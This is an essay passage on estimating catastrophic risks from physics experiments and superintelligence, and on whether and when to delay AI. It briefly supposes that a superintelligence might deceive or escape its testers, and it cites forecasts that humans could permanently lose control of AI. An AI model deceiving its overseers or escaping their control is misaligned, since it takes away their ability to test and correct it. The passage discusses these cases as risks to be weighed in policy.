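In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion releases more heat, so the reaction might spread until it burned the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and thought the disaster extremely unlikely.

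A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, and the physicists applied the same test to the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily, then compared the energy released with the energy the hot air would radiate away. The losses were greater at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and the air would also lose energy in another way, which made the real margin wider. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental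 support.

The famous figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with Arthur Compton, who was in charge of Oppenheimer's work in 1942. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. In the version Joy repeats, three in a million was the estimate, not the limit. Bethe rejected the story in 1976 and insisted that ignition was impossible.

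The 1946 report supports Bethe to the extent that it gives a ratio of energies rather than a probability of ignition. If the losses really exceed the gains, the fire can't spread, and any remaining chance of disaster comes from a possible mistake by the physicists. To set his limit, if he ever set one, Compton would have needed an estimate of how often such calculations are wrong.

In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen. The designers had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which turned out to supply most of the energy (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were experts who knew that the stakes were high. Their mistake doesn't mean that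 the wartime calculation about whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was as likely to be wrong, since it had a safety margin and deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But the people who checked it were also building the bomb, in secret, so few outsiders could have found a mistake.

### The colliders

The second case was much more public. In 1999, as the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, some people worried that it might create a black hole. Johnson's legal study *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek, while trying to reassure them, brought up strangelets. These hypothetical lumps of matter might convert any ordinary matter they touched into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but reporters were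 soon asking about it.

The disaster could happen only if strangelets existed, formed stable lumps, carried a negative charge (theory favoured a positive one), and were small enough for RHIC to make. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the physicists Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the proposed mechanisms and that there was no reason to delay.

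The case for safety rested partly on cosmic rays, the fast particles from space that Rees and Hut had cited in answer to the fear about empty space. Cosmic rays also strike the Moon, which would probably not exist if such collisions could destroy a planet.

The argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies on at great speed and may pass through the target harmlessly. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave something moving slowly enough to stay. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to close this gap in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars, and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, and from this the three calculated that the chance of a disaster was below two in a billion for each year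 that RHIC ran.

With about six billion people alive, a two-in-a-billion annual risk of killing everyone amounts to 12 expected deaths a year, or 120 over a decade. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 12 bystanders a year. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), by the physicist Adrian Kent, argued that a risk this high would be unacceptable even after counting the benefits of the research. Two in a billion was only an upper bound, and the true risk may have been zero, but Kent objected that people had found the bound reassuring without first asking how much risk was acceptable. He accepted that stricter limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but said that nobody should use a safety analysis to justify a decision already made.

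Kent had also argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that ordinary scientific habits are wrong for judging catastrophic risks. Scientists often dismiss an idea that has a 1% chance of being true, because otherwise they would never finish their work. But even a one-in-a-million chance of having overlooked a way to destroy the Earth is alarming.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, revived the fear of black holes. Wilczek had given theoretical reasons why colliders of that era could not produce them, but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), later work in string theory undermined his assumptions. Physicists mostly replied that the tiny black holes would evaporate at once. But nobody had observed this evaporation, and some physicists had suggested using colliders to test it.

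CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) again compared the collider with cosmic rays. It estimated that over 3 × 10²² equally energetic cosmic rays have hit the Earth, while each of the LHC's two largest detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's collisions more than 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

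These figures don't remove the difference between fast and slow products. Giddings and Mangano addressed it in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to work if the previous one failed. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, and any harm would already have happened. If they were both stable and neutral, the ones made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole that could destroy the Earth within the Earth's natural lifetime would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers still observe old ones.

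This argument is far better than one that depends on a single theory. Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Odds that low require more certainty than people are likely to have even in their own arithmetic.

### If the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues worked out what to do with such numbers. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

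*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the odds of a disaster that would kill everyone at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

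A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics may be more reliable, but the calculation about strangelets and exploding stars had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole calculation would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, far more than two in a billion.

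Ord and colleagues also point to an actual flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the case relied on the Earth's survival, which any observer would find however high the risk. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Someone who shares Thomas's doubts about the anthropic shadow may think the flaw less serious than Ord and colleagues do.

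When the reported chance is one in a billion, the true risk can hardly be any lower, so doubt about the report's argument nearly always pushes the estimate up. If the reported chance were 50%, a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues' reasoning could also be wrong, but allowing for this changes little. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should simply believe the report, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

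The number people know least about is the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails. A bridge may stand even if the proof that it is safe contains a mistake. If the probability of disaster after a failed argument is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. The total risk therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the technology would seem without the safety argument.

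Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume the chance was that low without further argument, and concluded that the 2008 review should not be treated as final. The LHC started up anyway without causing a disaster, but that doesn't show that the review was thorough enough.

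They may have been too severe. Even if part of the argument failed, the continued existence of white dwarfs would still be some evidence against the disaster. Three fully independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, would all fail only one time in a billion. The three in this case were not fully independent, because the same two physicists made them using much of the same physics, but all three were still much less likely to fail than any one alone.

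Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that if there is no plausible way for dropping it to end the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two chances cancel. This is also the best reply to Manson. A warning begins to count only when someone can explain how the disaster would happen and why one choice makes it more likely than the other.

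### Whether anyone can estimate the risk from AI

Established physics and billions of years of cosmic rays provided evidence that the colliders were safe. No similar evidence exists for superintelligence, so most published estimates of the risk come from asking people what they think.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest such survey in late 2023. They wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Different people received differently worded questions. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question specified that people's inability to control the systems would be the cause, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the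 broader one.

Other surveys give lower figures. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts on various risks debated 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over a year or two. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would make humans extinct by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that months of discussion had barely narrowed.

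The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In a 2024 essay, they write that a risk can be estimated soundly by counting past events, as insurers do with accidents, or by calculating from known laws, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path. Neither method works for superintelligence, because there are no past cases to count and no theory predicts what one would do. That leaves personal judgement, which they say produces guesses with a false air of precision. A good record in ordinary forecasting helps little, because it can't show whether a forecaster is accurate about very rare events. For example, if someone gives a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts might have been perfect or ten times too high. Perfect forecasts would produce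 this result about 37% of the time.

There are good reasons not to calculate a policy directly from the 5% estimate. Grace's survey respondents gave different answers when the wording changed, and experts at building AI aren't necessarily experts at predicting its effects. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

Uncertainty isn't a reason to treat the risk as zero. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that AI would change the world so radically that nobody could predict the result, and that people should therefore go ahead with it. The blogger Scott Alexander replied by describing the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which people conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He pointed out that if astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find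 this comforting.

Cowen's argument is better than that summary suggests. He thinks every distant future is unpredictable, including those in which people hold AI back, so extinction is only one remote possibility among many. Like Manson's objection, this works only if people have no more reason to expect disaster from building a superintelligence than from not building one. Alexander thinks they do have more reason, because a superintelligence would be powerful and its makers might not control its aims. People can examine that claim even if they can't turn it into a percentage.

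*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. People have only rough and disputed probabilities for many decisions. Launching was also a choice, so the managers couldn't avoid a judgement by declaring the numbers too uncertain.

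Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore be right, and so can Alexander. Nobody knows whether the risk is 0.4% or 5%, and a policy that makes sense only at exactly 5% is a bad policy. But at 0.4%, the expected death toll among people now alive would still be 32 million. Someone who thinks the risk is small enough to ignore must believe it is thousands of times smaller than the superforecasters' figure. That claim is also precise and confident, and it needs the kind of support that physicists gave for the LHC's safety.

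### Who has to prove what

When nobody can supply a reliable number, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Supporters of the presumption for progress put it on the critics. A group of environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 put it on "the proponent of an activity". Sunstein remarks that the effect of this rule depends on what proponents must show. If they must show that there is no risk at all, nobody could introduce anything. If they only have to present evidence that the benefits exceed the harms, the rule amounts to little more than ordinary good sense.

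Dividing the burden of proof is fairer. A physicist might need years to refute a disaster that somebody invented in an afternoon, so the person who gives the warning should have to present a case first. The exception already requires them to explain how the harm would reach everyone, and they should also offer some evidence that the steps are possible. They shouldn't have to show that the disaster is probable, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be serious enough. Teller's question about nitrogen met this standard, because fusion was real and nobody yet knew whether it would spread. The fear of strangelets barely met it, because several unlikely things would all have had to be true.

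After that, the burden of proof should pass to the people who want to build the technology. They usually know most about it and can run the tests, and they expect to gain from it while everyone else shares the danger. The more people a failure would kill, the stronger their case should be. They can't offer certainty, but they can give several arguments that don't all depend on the same assumption, as Giddings and Mangano did, and publish them for others to criticize.

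They also shouldn't be the only judges. Wilczek was reviewing a danger he had already called implausible, and a delay at RHIC could have helped its rival, CERN. People who want a particular answer are more likely to miss a mistake in the argument for it, though that doesn't make the review wrong. Kent, like Ord and colleagues, recommends having one team argue that a project is safe while another tries to show that it is dangerous. The second team needs access to the details and enough time, and its members' careers shouldn't depend on the project going ahead.

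Builders' failure to show that a technology is safe doesn't prove that it is deadly or that people should give it up forever. When Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, physicists couldn't yet have written the 1946 report on the question. Until the builders have an answer, they can continue any work that doesn't itself carry the danger.

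## What delay costs, and how much risk it is worth accepting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a technology would end those deaths, Andreessen would be right that delay kills people, and a year's delay would kill that many. But extinction would kill everyone, so a delay that makes it less likely could still save more lives than are lost during it. If we count every life equally and include only people now alive, a year's delay is worth accepting when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

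The case for waiting still depends on how much of the risk a year of waiting would remove, but the size of the risk limits how long people should wait. If the risk is 3%, four years of ordinary deaths equal the expected deaths from the technology, so nobody who compares deaths this way would wait longer than four years, even if waiting removed the risk completely.

Assuming that the technology would end all deaths gives the highest possible estimate of the lives lost to delay. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points. The calculation also slightly overstates the deaths caused by waiting, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the disaster anyway. With a 20% risk of extinction, correcting for this lowers the original threshold from 0.75 to about 0.6 points.

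Counting lives equally makes more sense for a treatment that would end ageing than for an ordinary medicine, because ending ageing would give an old person and a child much the same future. Most of the people who die in a given year are old, and an ordinary medicine might give them only a few more years, while extinction would take decades from a child. In that case, counting years instead of lives would favour delay.

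The 0.75% is also an average over people whose chances of dying differ widely. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a one in a thousand chance of dying this year, so she gains from a delay even if it lowers the technology's risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. A patient with an even chance of dying this year would gain only if the delay lowered that risk by tens of percentage points. The calculation's most important assumption is that only people now alive count.

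### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyzes this trade-off in detail and mostly favors speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of disease and old age. Without surgery, the heart patient might live for several months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health.

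This is a good reply to anyone who treats not building as safe, but humanity isn't dying in the way the patient is. When the people now alive die, their children and grandchildren will replace them, and a heart operation doesn't put a patient's descendants at risk. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of existing people, postpones the question of future generations, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

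His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of about 73. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

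(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Nearly all of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. The break-even risk also drops from 97% to about 44% if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, a rate Bostrom uses in his later models. He also notes that few people would flip a coin to double their remaining life or die immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already have many. With a typical estimate from health economists of how quickly that value declines, the simple model gives a break-even risk of about 93%.

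Few people want to choose between now and never, however, so the more useful models are about when to launch. Suppose the risk starts at *p* and safety research lowers it at a steady rate *r*. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, the waiting time that gives people now alive the longest lives on average is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

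where ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives zero or less, they should launch at once. With a death rate of 1 in 40 before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after it, the formula gives these waiting times.

| Risk if launched now | Research removes 5% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
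| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

People should wait longest when the risk is high and research makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, they soon have little left to gain by waiting, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves almost nothing.

The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 1 in 40 gives people 40 more years on average, but it implies over 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With a 20% risk and research that removes 5% of it each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. At the actual death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of nearly eleven years. The best wait is somewhat shorter, because the death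 rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it's still several years.

Discounting the future also usually lengthens the wait. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight months in the table become about two and a half years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. Discounting can have the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

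Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a superintelligent system that is ready to deploy, because they can then test it, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with their research. Until then, they have to work on weaker systems. He expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing for some months, or a few years, before full deployment.

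This advice assumes, as his models do, that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study the finished system. If a superintelligence could deceive its testers or escape from them, testing would be dangerous too, and some of the delay would have to come before anyone built it. Grace made a similar point about delaying the release of a model when the danger lies in its training.

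The advice would also change if ordinary medicine improved. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that research without superintelligence would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI and lose less than they would now lose by waiting ten. Anyone who wants superintelligence mainly for a longer life therefore has a reason to support narrower research on ageing, as Grace suggested.

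### Riches and long life

Superintelligence might also make people rich, and the economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk they should accept for that. In his model, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer (the curvature of utility).

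An invented example shows why. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person spends in that year. If income grows to *c* times its present level, the value of a year becomes

*u*(*c*) = 6 + (*c*^(1−*γ*) − 1) / (1 − *γ*),

where *γ* measures the curvature. When *γ* is 1 the formula becomes 6 + ln *c*, and every doubling of income adds the same amount. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. A person who would live equally long either way should accept any risk of immediate death below 1 − 6/*u*(*c*).

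If income rises tenfold, that limit is 28% when *γ* is 1 and 13% when *γ* is 2. If income rises a hundredfold, it is 43% when *γ* is 1 but only 14% when *γ* is 2. When *γ* is 2, the limit can't exceed 14.3% however much income rises, because the value of a year can never exceed 7. When *γ* is 1, the value of a year has no ceiling, so for enough money the person should accept almost any risk.

So two people can agree on the danger and the economic benefits and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Most people probably care less about each further doubling of their income once they are comfortable. Jones has argued elsewhere that this makes safety a kind of luxury, because richer people gain less from another purchase and have more to lose by dying. He and Robert Hall used the same idea to explain why countries spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer.

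Longer life is different because it adds years instead of making each one a little better. In the same example, someone who values all years alike would accept a risk of up to 50% to double the rest of her life, even with no extra income. Jones found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI reduces mortality. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends more on AI's potential medical benefits than on its economic ones.

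### Objections to adding up years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but he was dismayed by the paper on timing. He objects that it leaves out future generations, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Philosophers often work out what follows from one moral view at a time, and Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. But a politician who reads about the heart patient may not notice how much the comparison leaves out.

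Häggström also complains that the models count how long and how well people live but ignore most of what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and expects them to find the question absurd. This isn't conclusive, since patients do accept dangerous operations once they understand their illness. But people also care about more than their own years of life. Bostrom considers a grandmother who would wait for her grandchildren's sake, and replies that the young care about their grandparents too, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. His reply covers only living relatives, not the great-grandchildren she hopes for.

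The objection about consent is harder to answer. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but whoever launches superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people without asking them. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. A supporter of speed could answer that nobody asks the dying whether they agree to a delay. That's true, but everyone who survives a delay can still take part in the decision, whereas extinction would leave no one to decide.

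Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed. He thinks the objection that a person of 80 has already had a full life confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

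Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom explains that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. So by the simple launch model, it would be equally acceptable to kill 97% of humanity to give the other 3% another 1,400 years, which almost everyone would call monstrous. For anyone who cares about future people, gambling with everyone's life is even worse than this, because the surviving 3% could have children.

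Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology continue is not, and that the killing would treat victims and survivors very unequally. He is right about the model, but the distinction between killing people and letting technology continue helps his case less, because people would have to launch the superintelligence.

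The same problem arises with less extreme numbers. In the table, people who face a 50% risk that falls by a twentieth each year should launch after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. By the same arithmetic, they should be willing to kill about 2.6 billion people so that the others could live for 1,400 years. This is a strong reason not to decide by average life expectancy alone, though it doesn't show that the benefits to people now alive are unimportant.

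### Sixteen months or ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom came close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by millions of years. If humanity could have a good future lasting a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a hundredth of that future, or ten million years of delay. If only people now alive count, and the technology would end death, the same reduction is worth about 16 months of delay.

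These answers differ because Bostrom changed whose lives he counts, not because he discovered that AI is safer than he used to think. The earlier paper took the impersonal view, which holds that the good in possible future lives matters no matter who lives them. It already accepted that people with a person-affecting view would have to modify its conclusion.

Many people hold neither view fully. They would be horrified if humanity ended, but they don't think a possible person a million years from now matters as much as their neighbour. For someone who thinks losing the whole future would be as bad as the eight billion deaths, extinction is twice as bad as the deaths alone, and a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk by about 0.38 points instead of 0.75. If extinction is ten times as bad, 0.075 points is enough. Even moderate concern for the future therefore makes delay much easier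 to justify, and the argument doesn't depend on trillions of possible people.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argues that the impersonal view supports delaying AI less clearly than its defenders suppose. AIs that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that did so would leave nothing of value. A utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible shouldn't care whether humans or machines enjoy it. The usual case for delay therefore also has to assume that the survival of the human species matters for its own sake, and strict utilitarians reject that kind of preference.

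Barnett allows that a utilitarian could favour delay by arguing that the AIs would have no conscious experience, or would cause great suffering. But he says advocates of delay seldom make this case and often believe AIs could be conscious. When somebody replied that a civilisation of AIs would probably be worth less than ours, he answered that we know too little to say, and that it could just as well be worth more.

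He is right that the argument from future lives is incomplete without a reason to think that a future run by AIs would be worse. But ignorance doesn't make the two futures equal, since we know that human lives can be worth living and don't know whether an AI's can. If AIs killed eight billion people, that would also be some evidence that they didn't care much about anyone else's well-being. If there is a one in ten chance that their civilisation would be worth nothing, and otherwise it would be as good as ours, a utilitarian would still accept a delay of one million years, instead of ten million, to lower the risk by one percentage point. His argument also doesn't apply to an engineered virus, which would leave no civilisation behind.

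Barnett agrees that the death of everyone now alive would be a disaster. He thinks delay would be rational for people alive today if extinction were very likely, but that they would do better to speed AI up if the risk is below about 15%. The break-even calculation doesn't support a cut-off of that kind. If a year of research would remove a tenth of a 15% risk, it would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which is twice the share of people who would die because of the year's delay.

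### Dangers that continue during a delay

On the impersonal view, a year of ordinary deaths hardly affects the total, but a delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because he thinks a superintelligence could help with those dangers, for example by preventing wars and countering engineered germs.

How much this matters depends on the danger. Ord puts the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids at one in 10,000 over the next century, or about one in a million a year, so they are a poor reason to hurry. He puts the total risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about one in fifteen for the other human dangers, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. Even if a good superintelligence would remove all of that risk, a year's delay is worthwhile on the impersonal view if it lowers the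 risk from AI by more than about 0.07 points, which is less than a tenth of the threshold set by ordinary deaths.

The yearly figure might change. Bostrom worries that AI just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons, or raise tensions between countries until they went to war. A pause at that stage would leave the world in more danger than a pause today, so he would keep it short. Leopold Aschenbrenner has made a similar argument about economic growth. Humanity may already be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth could then increase its chances of surviving, even if it raised the risk for a while, because it would end this stage sooner.

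The argument is sound if the danger depends on how long people stay at that stage, and if the next stage is safer. If the danger comes from inventing the next technology, hurrying doesn't reduce it. A superintelligence that made wars less likely but biological weapons easier to build might not reduce the total danger.

In Damon Binder's model, which Bostrom also summarises, waiting is worthwhile only while a year of research reduces the risk of extinction from superintelligence by more than the risk from other dangers that year. Suppose that superintelligence initially has a 20% chance of causing extinction, that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 29 years, until the risk from superintelligence has fallen below 1%. Bostrom's model of the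 interests of people now alive gave a wait of eight months for the same initial risk and rate of research progress.

### What people learn by waiting

Part of the value of waiting is that people can still change their minds. Say that a technology has a probability *p* of being fatal, and that a year of study has a probability *q* of revealing this if it's true. *L* is the number of lives that a fatal technology would take, and *c* is the number lost in a year's delay if the technology is good. Assuming that the study never raises a false alarm, waiting is better than going ahead when

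*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The left side is the option value of waiting, and the right side is the loss from waiting. If *p* is 5%, *L* is everyone alive and *c* is 0.75% of them, the study needs at least a 14% chance of detecting the danger. The formula also shows that information is worthless if nobody will act on it, because *q* is effectively zero when a company would launch whatever the tests revealed. Bostrom makes this point about safety tests, and finds that the best plan is a rule for launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than a fixed date.

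People can also learn by using a technology, as Wildavsky stressed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. Learning by doing is quick but may commit people to something harmful, because in the model nobody can scale a technology back down. Waiting is safer but postpones the benefits. Some cases require both, such as when a side effect appears only after people have used something widely for several years.

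Their model also includes a firm that is more willing to gamble than the public, because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains or because other people suffer some of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the public the best result the regulator can guarantee. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusts the next cap as evidence arrives. A firm that chooses to stay below the cap has probably learned something worrying, and if caution is worthwhile even for a firm that likes risk, it's worthwhile for everyone else. Of the rules that offer this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator has no reason to abandon later.

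This supports a slowdown that responds to evidence more than a halt of fixed length. It doesn't show what the speed limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open that question, who should set the limit, and how to enforce it. They judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That may be right in hindsight, but it doesn't show that the letter was a mistake at the time.

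The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a pause would actually lower the danger. Some of the danger comes from having a powerful AI in use and grows with every month, while some comes from each advance to a stronger one. A pause stops the advances, but the existing system remains dangerous throughout. If *m* is the protection that researchers gain from a month's work, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of a month spent standing still, a short pause lowers the risk when

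*m* × *A* > *w*.

This favours pausing early, when the existing system is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger is still to come. Gan illustrates it with judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers this to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce that drop, so it isn't a finding. The useful result is that, if safety research continues at its usual level, a pause that begins after about month 16 raises the risk, because the AI is already very dangerous by then and little development remains to be made safer.

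Gan's early pause seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. They differ about what researchers can learn in advance. If work on weak systems protects people from strong ones, an early pause is better. In Gan's example, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9 if, as AI improves, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, waiting until month 9 instead of pausing immediately only reduces the risk from 30% to 27%.

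An early pause can lower the risk even if researchers learn nothing during it, because companies keep acquiring computer chips and later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. Without that effect, the pause would only add a year of danger. In the example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points for this reason alone, while one that begins after month 13 raises it. Gan warns that the benefit could disappear if rapid progress is more dangerous. If researchers learn nothing, slowing research for the whole period instead of stopping it for a year raises the risk by about five points, because companies spend longer at every stage.

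A limit on danger can also conflict with a limit on delay. Suppose a government promises to keep the whole industry's danger below about 5% a month and to delay nothing by more than a year, the time a rival might need to catch up. In Gan's example, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A plan that puts safety first could keep both if research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes, with an 8% risk remaining at that level. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, a real loss but a small one compared with the danger the plan removes. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government couldn't know beforehand which promise it would have to break.

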